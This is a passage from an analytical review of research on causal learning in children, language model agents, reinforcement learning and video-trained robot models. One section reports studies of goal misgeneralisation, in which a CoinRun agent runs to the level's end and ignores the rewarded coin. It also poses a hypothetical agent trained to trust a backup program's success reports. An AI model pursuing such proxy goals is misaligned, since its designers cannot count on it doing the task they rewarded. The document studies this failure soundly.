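Those children learned from demonstrations. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 four- and five-year-olds explore a virtual detector with three objects. The children first lit it up after 12 to 24 seconds on average, but kept playing for a few minutes. Those who had first seen one machine of each kind tried about 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, compared with about 3.8 for those who had seen only ambiguous examples.

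The children were more likely to call a real blicket a blicket than to call another object one, but they often made mistakes. The researchers did not ask them which rule the machine followed. So the study shows that young children experiment spontaneously and learn something from it, but gives less support to the idea that they are expert scientists.

*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) tested AI systems of the time on the same detector, and they had difficulty with it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Agents trained by reinforcement learning or by imitation learned the causal structures they met in training but could not handle new ones. The language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the structure from a record of observations.

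### The bias of language model agents

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the detector into a text game. The agent puts objects on the machine or takes them off, one at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then has to say which are blickets. Every model they tested did worse with eight objects than with four, and the models generally did worse under the conjunctive rule.

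The conjunctive rule need not be harder to discover. A program that always took the step with the greatest expected information gain worked out how the machine operated every time, in about the same number of steps for either rule. Some of the language models eliminated possibilities more slowly than a program that moved objects at random.

The models also had trouble interpreting good evidence. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the best program's records, all the models improved under the conjunctive rule, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. A learner may reasonably prefer the more familiar rule when the evidence is ambiguous, but these records are consistent with only one answer.

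GX-Chen and colleagues repeated one of the earlier experiments to compare the models with people. Each model saw evidence that a machine was conjunctive, followed by ambiguous results for new objects on the same machine. One of the new objects could be a blicket only if the rule was conjunctive. Four-year-olds usually said it was a blicket. Most models leaned towards the disjunctive rule, as adults do.

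The researchers largely removed this bias without retraining. They had the models suggest many different hypotheses, gave each the same weight, and told the models to choose steps that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. With enough hypotheses, the models did equally well under both rules. They could evidently understand and test the conjunctive rule but seldom considered it without prompting.

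GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models acquired the bias from text written by adults. This fits the cultural technology view, since a tool that transmits human knowledge would also transmit human errors. But the experiment shows only that the models' bias resembles that of adults, and models do not share every human bias about causes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested more than 20 models on cases in which two causes can produce the same effect. For example, if the lawn is wet and we learn that it rained, it becomes less likely that the sprinkler was on. People tend to adjust too little for this, but most of the models did not share that tendency. The models followed the stated rules more closely, whereas people seemed to allow for causes that nobody had mentioned.

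### Exploring and watching

Adults may have done poorly in the earlier blicket experiments because researchers only let them watch. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a detector and four objects, and called the blickets "nexioms" so that participants would not recognise the task.

People in one group, the explorers, chose which combinations to test and when to stop. Each person in a second group watched one explorer's tests and their results. Psychologists call this a yoked comparison because both members of a pair receive the same data. People in a third group proposed their own tests but received the outcomes of an explorer's tests. The table shows how each group of 51 people did under the conjunctive rule.

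| Group | Identified the exact set of nexioms | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explored | 69% | 82% |
| Watched an explorer | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but received an explorer's outcomes | 12% | 57% |

The watchers had the same evidence as the explorers, so the difference must come from how people used it. Samiei and colleagues argue that explorers can test the hypotheses they have in mind. A watcher may have a doubt that the explorer never checks, and has to stop when the explorer does. Watching may also be less engaging.

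Acting can therefore help people direct limited attention to the evidence they need, a benefit that the causal hierarchy theorem does not describe.

The third group's low score is harder to interpret. Samiei and colleagues take it to show that planning tests is little use without seeing their outcomes. But if someone proposes testing A and B, and the light comes on because an explorer tested C and D, the outcome will mislead them unless they know what the explorer did. The score may mainly show that false feedback is worse than no feedback.

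Samiei and colleagues also ran six language models as explorers. The next table gives the percentage of trials in which each learner identified both the rule and the exact set of nexioms.

| Learner | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who explored | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% |
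| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because each model's 24 trials per rule are six arrangements repeated four times, which give less independent evidence than 24 different people would.

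The most interesting failure was by DeepSeek's reasoning model. It had interpreted complete records almost perfectly in the study by GX-Chen and colleagues, but when it had to gather its own evidence here, it usually got the conjunctive rule wrong, probably in part because it chose poor tests.

The paper also claims that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions, but it describes only models that did choose them, so it cannot support the claim. As with CausaLab, a fair test would give a second copy of each model the experiments that the first copy chose.

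### When the rule changes

In the study by Alderete and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes under either standard rule. But the prompt named both rules, so the model did not have to think of the conjunctive rule itself.

Alderete and colleagues at the company Amigo AI therefore made the detector change its rule partway through. At first, objects A and B together light it up. After this has worked a certain number of times, a different rule applies, and in the hardest version the detector needs C, D and E together. The agent is not told that the rule can change, so it has to realise that the old one has stopped working.

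They compared three versions of the agent. The first received only the task description. The second also received a four-stage plan to test single objects, test combinations, evaluate its hypotheses and verify its answer. The third had both the plan and monitors. A smaller model checked the agent's recent results for signs of problems, such as a rule that had stopped working, and if it found any, the system prompted the agent to investigate.

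| Agent | Correct after seeing a result under the new rule | Answered before seeing any such result | Correct in all 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22 of 30 | 7 | 70% |
| With the plan | 31 of 33 | 14 | 68% |
| With the plan and monitors | 41 of 43 | 3 | 90% |

In the remaining runs, the agent answered correctly before the rule changed. The plan made the agent better at finding the new rule, but it also led to more runs in which the rule changed just before the agent answered. The monitors mostly prevented this by keeping the agent from answering too early.

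Alderete and colleagues conclude that current agents lack the ability to revise their set of hypotheses and that this kind of scaffolding can provide it. Their results count against the first claim, since the plain agent found the new rule in 73% of the runs where it had a chance to. In all eight failures, it named all five objects. It had noticed the change but had not worked out which objects it could remove.

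The monitors also contain human knowledge, because the designers wrote the hypothesis that the rule might have changed and told the smaller model when to suggest it. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that their system selects from hypotheses prepared in advance and does not invent new ones. On this point the scaffolded agent still fits Gopnik's description.

The scaffolding did not help with other unfamiliar rules. When the right objects lit up the machine only 70% of the time, all three versions got 73–77% of the answers right. When the order of placing the objects mattered, the plain agent succeeded in 20% of runs and the fully scaffolded one in 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents had done almost perfectly in an earlier series with an order rule, so it is unclear how difficult such rules are for them in general.

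### How far the cultural technology view holds

A language model can answer some questions about interventions because its training text records other people's experiments. People also depend on what others have found out. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never tested it. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) includes learning from demonstrations and explanations in its account of how humans understand causes. So a model's reliance on other people's findings does not show that it lacks causal knowledge. The dispute is about whether it can discover causal relationships itself.

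The comparison with a library fits less well once a model acts. GPT-5 tested four objects to find out which would activate a machine. The answer could not have been in any book, because a program had just set up the machine at random, so GPT-5 discovered a causal fact, although a very simple one. The unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 provide stronger evidence, because the agent also has to discover the rules.

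Gopnik's view allows for this. Big Think quotes Yiu and colleagues as saying that AI systems would need some kind of "embodied active, curious" intervention to innovate. The agents in the blicket studies are active, but they have no bodies, and any curiosity comes from outside. For example, GX-Chen and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that it is "an intelligent, curious agent" and set its goal.

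Models may also succeed on the blicket detector partly because they have been trained on text about it. Psychologists have published papers about the detector for more than two decades, and a model trained on them could have learned that the surprising answer is the conjunctive one. Renaming the blickets does little to prevent this, because the task is still recognisable. A model that applies a method from the literature to a new machine still learns from its own results, but it did not invent the method.

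The adult-like bias is weak evidence for either side. It suggests that models absorb human habits of thought, as Gopnik's view predicts. But adults have the same bias and are still causal learners, so the bias cannot show that models are not causal learners.

### Results that would count against each side

If agents regularly discovered kinds of rule that neither their training text nor their designers had suggested, that would count against the cultural technology view. Alderete and colleagues propose an experiment to test for this. An agent with a lasting memory would face a series of machines, each with new object names and rules that change at some point. If the agent came to look for such changes sooner, it would have learned a general fact about causes from its own experience. In the existing study, the agent's memory was wiped after each machine, so it could not carry over what it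 had learned.

The opposite view, that language model agents are causal learners in their own right, would be less plausible if their success depended on how closely a task resembled their training text. A reasonable test would use a machine that lights up only for an odd number of blickets. It has the same objects and causal graph as the standard detector, and a learner can identify its rule with a few well-chosen experiments. If models that do well under the standard rules kept proposing those rules after their own results had ruled them out, they would be relying on their training text over the evidence they had collected.

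## Does reinforcement learning teach causes, or only cues that paid off?

A model that relies on human text can inherit human mistakes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems can avoid this by training mainly on data from their own interactions with the world. They suggest that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People abandoned such ideas by testing them against the world, and an agent that cannot run such tests will only repeat what people already believe.

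Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as a user's sleep or resting heart rate, rather than a person's opinion of the agent's advice. They also want agents to build a model that predicts what their actions will do, and to correct it as they go, so that they can plan in terms of their actions' "causal effect upon the world". This proposal fits Pearl's hierarchy, in which Bareinboim and his colleagues place reinforcement learning on the interventional level.

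One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and produced 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This is an easy setting for learning by trial and error, because the rules never change and nothing relevant is hidden. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind did not progress from simulators to open-ended real-world problems.

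Outside such settings, an agent may choose its actions freely and still be unable to tell which action had which effect. The agent that edited a configuration file and restarted the server could have tried the restart alone, but in some environments no available action distinguishes between the possible causes.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies such a case in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so they varied in other ways.

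Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the hazards and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills when conditions change but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

The agent chose its moves from what it saw on the screen, so its data meet the condition for counting as interventions. They show that running right brings reward, but running right took the agent to both the coin and the end of the level. The rules "10 for reaching the coin" and "10 for reaching the end" therefore predicted the same rewards. More training on the same levels would not have helped, because no action in the game moves the coin. The program that braked when its dashboard light came on could correct its mistake once researchers let it act, but this agent was already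 acting throughout its training.

Two parts of the agent had even learned different cues. The policy, which picks the moves, had learned to move right, while the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were much higher there than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall.

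The agent had still learned a good deal about causes. It could not have crossed unfamiliar levels without having learned what its jumps do. It had jumped in many situations with different results, whereas the coin's position had never varied.

Similar errors appeared in other games. In one maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. When Langosco and colleagues offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Either choice was consistent with its training, in which colour and shape predicted the reward equally well.

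In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Keys do help cause the reward, unlike the end wall in CoinRun, but the agent had never encountered more keys than it needed.

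### How much variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to cope with coins placed anywhere.

It is surprising that 2% does so much, because ignoring the coin costs very little. Suppose a share ε of training levels have a randomly placed coin, and an agent that simply runs right hits the coin by accident in a share b of those. Compared with an agent that always gets the coin, it loses

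ε(1 − b)

of the total reward. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), gives an idea of b. An agent trained with the coin always at the end got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the standard agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out the coin. With b at 0.59 and ε at 0.02, the loss is about 0.8%. That was evidently enough to change what the agent learned. When ε is 0 there is no loss at all, and the agent's goal depends on which cue its network finds easier to learn.

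Variation does not always work so quickly. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then varied its position within a region around that corner. The agent went on using location as a cue until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

These remedies also require someone to know what to vary. The researchers knew that the coin mattered and the wall did not, so they moved the coin. In a real task, many features may accompany success, and the designers may not have noticed most of them. The researchers also intervened by moving the coin, so the agent got the causal information from their experiment.

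*CoinRun* proposes a method, ACE, in which the agent keeps learning in levels with randomly placed coins but receives no information about rewards there, and reports that this agent generalised to the right goal. The agent can learn from these levels that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but not which one is rewarded, so something else in the method must lead it to favour the coin.

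Silver and Sutton could reply that a proper experiential agent never stops learning, so it would soon learn that running right no longer earned a reward. This is a fair point about CoinRun, where the standard agent had finished training before the coin moved. But continued learning helps less when the correction comes late. Suppose an agent is rewarded whenever a backup program reports success, and in training every reported success produced a usable backup. If the program later reports success without producing a usable backup, the agent may not find out until someone needs the backup.

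### Language models trained on what code does

Software suits learning by experiment because an agent can change one line and rerun a program under otherwise identical conditions. *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter language model, which was trained on both code and records of code running.

Some of these records show the value of each local variable after each line of code, for more than 120 million Python functions. The team generated many of the inputs automatically, so these records are experiments on what the functions do. Other records show 3 million attempts by language models to repair software. For nearly half of these attempts, the team had created the fault on purpose, for example by swapping two variables, and had checked that tests then failed.

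Other models made these attempts, so Code World Model learned passively at this stage. It used tools itself only in later reinforcement learning. But if a record includes everything the acting model saw, that model's choices depended only on recorded information and chance. This is rarely true of records of human programmers. The team also kept the unsuccessful attempts. Discarding them would have hidden the effects of bad edits, much as CausalGame's data left out the drones that failed to return.

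The team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters to see what each kind of record contributes. The table shows how often each model predicted a function's output and how often it fixed real software bugs.

| Training data | Predicted the output | Fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Records of code changes | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus execution records | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus repair attempts | 74.5% | 22.1% |

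Execution records greatly improved the model's predictions of what code does, but they did not help it repair code. The repair attempts did, but they show what a capable model tends to try next as well as what each edit does, so the improvement may come from imitating that model.

The finished model fixed 53.9% of the faults with the tools it had trained on, but only 36.0% to 42.6% with two other teams' software for running agents. Part of its skill may therefore depend on familiar tools. But its score also fell to 42.1% when the team restricted it to ordinary shell commands, so the other tools may be less convenient.

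### Better predictions and better actions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a language model to predict what will follow an action and rewards predictions that are close to what happened. In household tasks outside the training distribution, agents that had this training before ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 90.1% of the time, compared with 79.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning alone. The paper attributes the improvement to the model's better knowledge of its environment.

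In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by giving some models false feedback. One model was rewarded for predicting results that came from other actions. Another was rewarded by coin toss, whatever it predicted. The table shows their results in ALFWorld, the set of text-based household tasks, when the agent could see a list of permitted actions.

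| Reward for predictions | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| Matching the true result | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Matching a wrong result | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Coin toss | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

The model trained on wrong results was much worse at predicting what its actions would do than the one trained on true results, but it succeeded almost as often. Without the list of permitted actions, the model trained on wrong results succeeded in 14.52% of attempts, compared with 8.95% for the other.

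All three kinds of training made the models consider more alternatives and cut the share of steps spent in repetitive loops from about 25% to between 2% and 3%. Much of the gain therefore came from correcting crude faults in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Knowledge of what actions do might matter more to an agent without those faults.

The coin toss also accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points by which predictions improved in ALFWorld, although it contained no information about households. The evidence that models learned the effects of actions is much stronger in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, where true feedback raised accuracy from 36.67% to 71.67% and the coin toss lowered it slightly. But success in one attempt rose only from 0.73% to 1.65%.

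These results seem to conflict with a control experiment in the earlier paper, where rewarding a model only for the format of its answers raised success in ALFWorld from 13.0% to just 15.1%. The difference may come from the training method, which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Once every answer has the right format, all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning. Rewards assigned by coin toss still differ between answers, so they keep changing the model. If so, the format control received too little effective training to be a fair comparison.

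*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model to predict its environment raised the accuracy of its predictions from 69.9% to 78.3% while it worked in a computer terminal. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that changing a mail server's routing would not help, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks the routing. This prediction shows knowledge of the order in which causes act, and the model used it to choose a better fix. However, the figures come from the developers and cover only the steps at which the model stated a prediction, which may differ before and after the training.

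None of these results shows that prediction training helps a model predict the effects of actions in an environment that works differently. The state changes that Che and colleagues tested were new to the models, but they came from the same environments as the training data. The 90.1% is a success rate, and their audit shows that success can rise without better predictions. Progress on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games isn't enough evidence either, because we can't tell from it which part of a model's training was responsible. Researchers could test the question directly by training models in ordinary simulated kitchens and then putting them in one where the microwave chills food. If prediction training teaches a model how to learn about causes, that model should need fewer trials to discover the change than one without the training.

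### Agents that build a causal graph while they act

Another approach is to make the agent's causal assumptions explicit and have the agent test them. *POLICYGRID* (Ehsan, Xia and Ortiz, 2026) describes a system for controlling buildings that treats each action as both a decision and an experiment. The system draws candidate arrows for a causal graph from independence tests, a neural network and a language model's suggestions. It then intervenes to test the uncertain arrows, keeps those with significant effects and removes the rest. A controller uses the graph to balance energy use against comfort.

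Ehsan and colleagues count each missing, extra or reversed arrow in a graph as an error. Their system made 0 to 2 errors in five settings and 13 in a large simulation. The best of ten other methods in each setting made 2 to 4 errors in the first five and 17 in the simulation. Some of those methods, such as PC, are designed for observational data, so we should expect a system that can intervene to do better.

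The results from real buildings are weaker evidence than they look. *PolicyGRID*, an earlier workshop abstract, reports an edge score of 0.89 under real-world conditions. A graph missing one of five arrows would get that score, so the real graphs may have been very small. One of the real-world settings was an existing dataset, where an agent cannot run new experiments. Nobody can directly observe a real building's true causal graph, so the score there depends on a reference graph that someone supplied.

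In the most useful comparison, which used the large simulation, the full system consumed less energy and breached the comfort limits less often than a version without the causal graph. This supports the claim that an explicit graph can improve control, at least when the variables have names and trying them out does little harm. But the system can test only what its actions can change. In CoinRun, an agent of this kind could list the coin and the wall as rival causes of its reward, but someone would still have to move the coin before the agent could tell which one was the cause.

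## Can a model learn what actions do mostly by watching?

Trial and error takes far more time and labor with a robot than with an agent in a video game, because each attempt happens in real time and someone often has to put the objects back afterwards. Video is easier to collect, and much of it shows people doing things successfully. Many researchers therefore want models to learn mostly by watching and only a little by acting.

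Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes passive predictive models, which learn regularities in what they observe, from action-conditioned models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. If people on film choose their actions a from what the camera shows, then

P(next | now) = Σ_a P(next | now, do(a)) P(a | now)

A passive model learns the left-hand side, which mixes what actions do with how often people take them. Suppose videos of people at a stiff door skip the moment when they might push it, and the door ends up open 72% of the time. People may push the door 90% of the time and succeed in 80% of those cases, or push it 80% of the time and succeed in 90%. If the videos show the pushes, a viewer can count how often they work, but a robot would still have to learn which of its motor commands produce a push.

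### Two stages of training

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns about the world from video and about motor commands from a small amount of robot data. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025, *V-JEPA 2*) first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having it predict what was missing.

The model's encoder network turns the visible parts of the clip into lists of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor estimates the representation of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. The model can therefore represent predictable things, such as the path of a moving object, and leave out details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

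With a small extra network trained on labelled clips, the model can then predict what people in kitchen videos will do one second later. The right action is among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. These predictions reflect what people tend to do, and Assran and colleagues acknowledge that predictions from the first stage do not directly take into account the causal effects of actions an agent might take.

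In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. That is about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video. The predictor receives the current representation, the state of the robot's hand and an action, and predicts the representation a quarter of a second later.

Assran and colleagues call the robot video "unlabeled" because they used no information about the task, the reward or whether the attempt succeeded. But the recordings include the hand's position and orientation and how far the gripper is open. The researchers calculated each action as the change in these values between frames.

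This definition of an action has a drawback. If an obstacle stops the arm, the data show a small movement, not a large command that failed. The predictor learns what accompanies movements that took place, so it may wrongly expect a blocked movement to succeed. (The operators' unrecorded reasons for moving the arm could also bias the data, as in any log of human decisions.)

To use the model, someone provides an image of the desired result. The program then looks for the actions that minimise

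‖ẑ(a₁, …, a_T) − z_goal‖₁

where ẑ is the predicted representation after T actions and z_goal is the representation of the goal image. It tries 800 random candidates, keeps the best, draws new candidates similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

### Success on real robots

Assran and colleagues tested the system, without further training, in two labs that do not appear in its robot data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate demonstrations from more than a million recorded robot trajectories. The table gives average success rates across the two labs.

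| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for so little robot data, but each lab ran only ten trials per task. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 44% and 97%. The arms were also the same type as the one in the training data, so the tests show that the model works in new rooms and with new objects, but they don't show whether it works on new kinds of robot. In the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied images of two intermediate stages, and the program moved on to the next image after a fixed number of steps, so the model did not have to work out the order of the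 stages.

The tests do not show how much the passive video contributed. Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, was trained further on the same robot dataset. In one of the labs it reached the target position 80% of the time but never completed a pick-and-place task, so a large amount of video is not enough by itself. However, Cosmos might have done better with more computing power. It took four minutes to choose an action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, while considering only a tenth as many candidates.

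*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it improved the passive stage. The original training scored only the predictions for hidden parts, which did little to make the model keep local detail about the visible ones. Scoring the visible parts as well produced a representation with much more information about shapes and distances. The paper reports a 20% improvement in grasping on real robots, which suggests that what a model learns by watching affects how well it can act.

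### Adding more robot data

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) kept the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of data from 12 kinds of robot, more than a hundred times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2 used. The robot receives a single image of the final result and has to work out the steps itself. The largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. V-JEPA 2's pick-and-place rate was much higher, but it was also given images of the intermediate steps.

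In simulated kitchens, models learned different abilities at different amounts of training computation. They learned to move the arm with about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, to move it while holding an object with about 3 × 10²⁰, and to get around an obstacle with between 10²¹ and 10²². No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²². In the pushing task, the arm starts and finishes in the same place, so the robot can reach the goal only if its model predicts that pushing will move the object. Models may take longer to learn a robot's effects on other objects because these depend on brief contacts, whereas its effect on its own arm is visible in almost every recording.

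### Guessing the actions from the video

Another approach is to recover the missing actions from the video. In *Learning to Act without Actions*, Schmidt and Jiang (2023) train two networks together. An inverse model takes two consecutive frames and produces a short code. A forward model takes the earlier frame and the code and reconstructs the later frame. The code is too small to contain the whole later frame, so it should contain only what the forward model cannot predict from the earlier one. Researchers hope that this is the action. They call such systems latent action models because the actions are latent, or hidden, in the video.

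The codes can then stand in for real actions. A policy learns to predict the code from the current frame, and another network learns to translate codes into motor commands from a small set of recordings with known actions. According to *VideoWorld* (2025), Google DeepMind's Genie instead predicts the next frame from earlier video and a code, so a person can steer a generated scene by choosing codes. *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes entirely from videos of people and only afterwards uses robot demonstrations with known actions.

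Schmidt and Jiang found that the codes closely matched the true actions, although the networks had never seen those actions. But the match depends on the agent causing most of what changes on screen.

### When the code records someone else's action

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analyse a simplified model in which every network is linear and each frame is the previous one plus two changes:

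o′ = o + q + ε

Here o and o′ are consecutive frames, q is the change caused by the agent, and ε is any other change, such as a person walking past or a shaking camera. They prove that if neither q nor ε can be predicted from o, training is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data by the directions in which they vary most. The code therefore records the largest changes, whether or not the agent caused them.

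Suppose the code can hold only one number, the agent's arm produces changes with a variance of 1, and a passer-by produces changes with a variance of 4. The error is 4 if the code records the arm and 1 if it records the passer-by, so training favours the passer-by. A larger code could hold both but would still mix them together. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the codes first captured whichever caused larger changes, the agent's actions or those of other agents. Random noise spread evenly over the image did little harm.

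Expert demonstrations cause a different problem. Suppose a cook in a set of videos always turns off the tap when the pot is full. The forward model can predict from the full pot that the water will stop, so the code need not record the cook's action. The model then learns the cook's habit as if it were a property of taps. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the codes contain less information about more predictable actions. They recommend collecting more varied, exploratory behaviour, although experts are most worth imitating.

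In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much irrelevant information gets into the codes of an existing model, LAPA. They used robot videos in which software had replaced the robot with a different-looking one that made the same movements. They computed a code from a frame with the original robot followed by a frame with the replacement, then gave the forward model the original frame and this code. If the code described only the movement, the output should have shown the original robot in its new position, but it looked more like the replacement.

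When Lee and colleagues compared the output with an image of the original robot, its squared error was about 5.4 times the usual level (7.3 dB worse in image quality), but only about 1.5 times (1.9 dB worse) when they compared it with an image of the replacement. This test exaggerates the practical problem, because robots do not change appearance between frames in ordinary video. But it shows that the code contains a partial copy of the next frame as well as a description of the movement.

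Using several cameras can help. Lee and colleagues show that if a code computed from one view has to predict the next frame in another, training favours changes that appear in both views. This should remove the effect of one camera shaking, but not the effect of a passer-by whom both cameras can see.

### What a few known actions can settle

Even a perfect latent action model cannot learn from video which motor command goes with which code. Suppose a robot has four buttons that move it left, right, up and down, and a model has found one code for each movement. There are 24 ways to match the buttons to the codes, but pressing three of the buttons once each is enough to find the correct match. So a little interaction can be very informative once watching has separated the actions.

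If the codes describe passers-by instead, pressing buttons afterwards will not help, because no button corresponds to any code. The model then needs to use known actions while it learns its codes. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested this on data with irrelevant changes that were correlated with the actions. An improved model without known actions doubled performance but did not match what was possible without the irrelevant changes. Supplying the true actions for 2.5% of the data while the model learned its codes improved performance significantly further. In the linear simulations by Zhang and colleagues, 1% was enough.

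Those small percentages can still amount to a lot of data, since 2.5% of a million hours is 25,000 hours, about 400 times the amount of robot data V-JEPA 2 used. The number of examples probably matters more than their share of the data. If so, a large video collection would need a much smaller percentage. *Segment to Focus* (2026) objects that relying on known actions at all defeats the purpose of these models, and looks for a way to do without them.

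Under stronger assumptions, video can reveal more. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that a training objective that also takes the entropy of the codes into account can identify suitable action codes under certain conditions. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) relies on knowing who is acting. If e is the demonstrator, then

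P(next | now, e) = Σ_a P(next | now, a) P(a | now, e)

Different people produce the same effects in different proportions, and with enough variety a model can separate the effects. For example, cautious drivers brake more often than hasty ones, but their brakes work the same way.

The method assumes that a demonstrator's identity affects what happens next only through the action. Identity is then similar to the instrumental variables that statisticians use to estimate a treatment's effect. The assumption would fail if cautious drivers also bought cars with better brakes, and the video might not show this.

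Even with these methods, a model cannot learn from video what an action does if nobody on film takes it. It may also fail to distinguish actions that look the same, such as holding a glass gently and holding it almost hard enough to break it. Robot data can fill these gaps only if the robot has tried the relevant actions.

V-JEPA 2 is sensitive to the camera's position, which shows a related limit. To predict what a command will do, the model has to infer from the image which way the robot's "left" points. The robot's base is often out of view, so the same image could fit several directions. Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. Known actions from other scenes could not settle which way "left" points in this one, but a robot could find out by moving its arm slightly and watching the result.

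### Beyond the training conditions

A planner may also consider actions unlike any in the training data, for which the model's predictions are less reliable. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the robot data. Errors also accumulate when a model bases new predictions on its earlier ones.

Better short-term predictions do not always lead to better plans. When Zholus and colleagues trained their models to predict only two steps ahead from their own output, larger models often did worse than smaller ones at getting around an obstacle. A model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. When the researchers extended this training to ten steps, larger models did better fairly consistently. The kitchens in these tests were new to the models, but the laws of physics were the same.

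Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the underlying law. Their model learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet at each point of its path. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples to get the forces right elsewhere. But when they searched for a formula that described the model's answers, they found a nonsensical law of force.

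Unlike the two-variable record, these data were enough to work out the force, because a planet's successive positions determine its acceleration, and force is proportional to acceleration. The model could predict orbits without this law because they follow regular curves, which it can continue without knowing what produces them. Someone who knows only the curves can predict where a planet will be next year, but not where a spacecraft will go after it fires its engine.

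The test shows how the model generalises from a few examples of forces, so some part of the network could still represent the law. But training on more orbits of the same kind may not fix the problem, because the model already predicts them accurately and learning the law would barely improve those predictions.

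## Does curiosity lead an agent to the experiments that matter?

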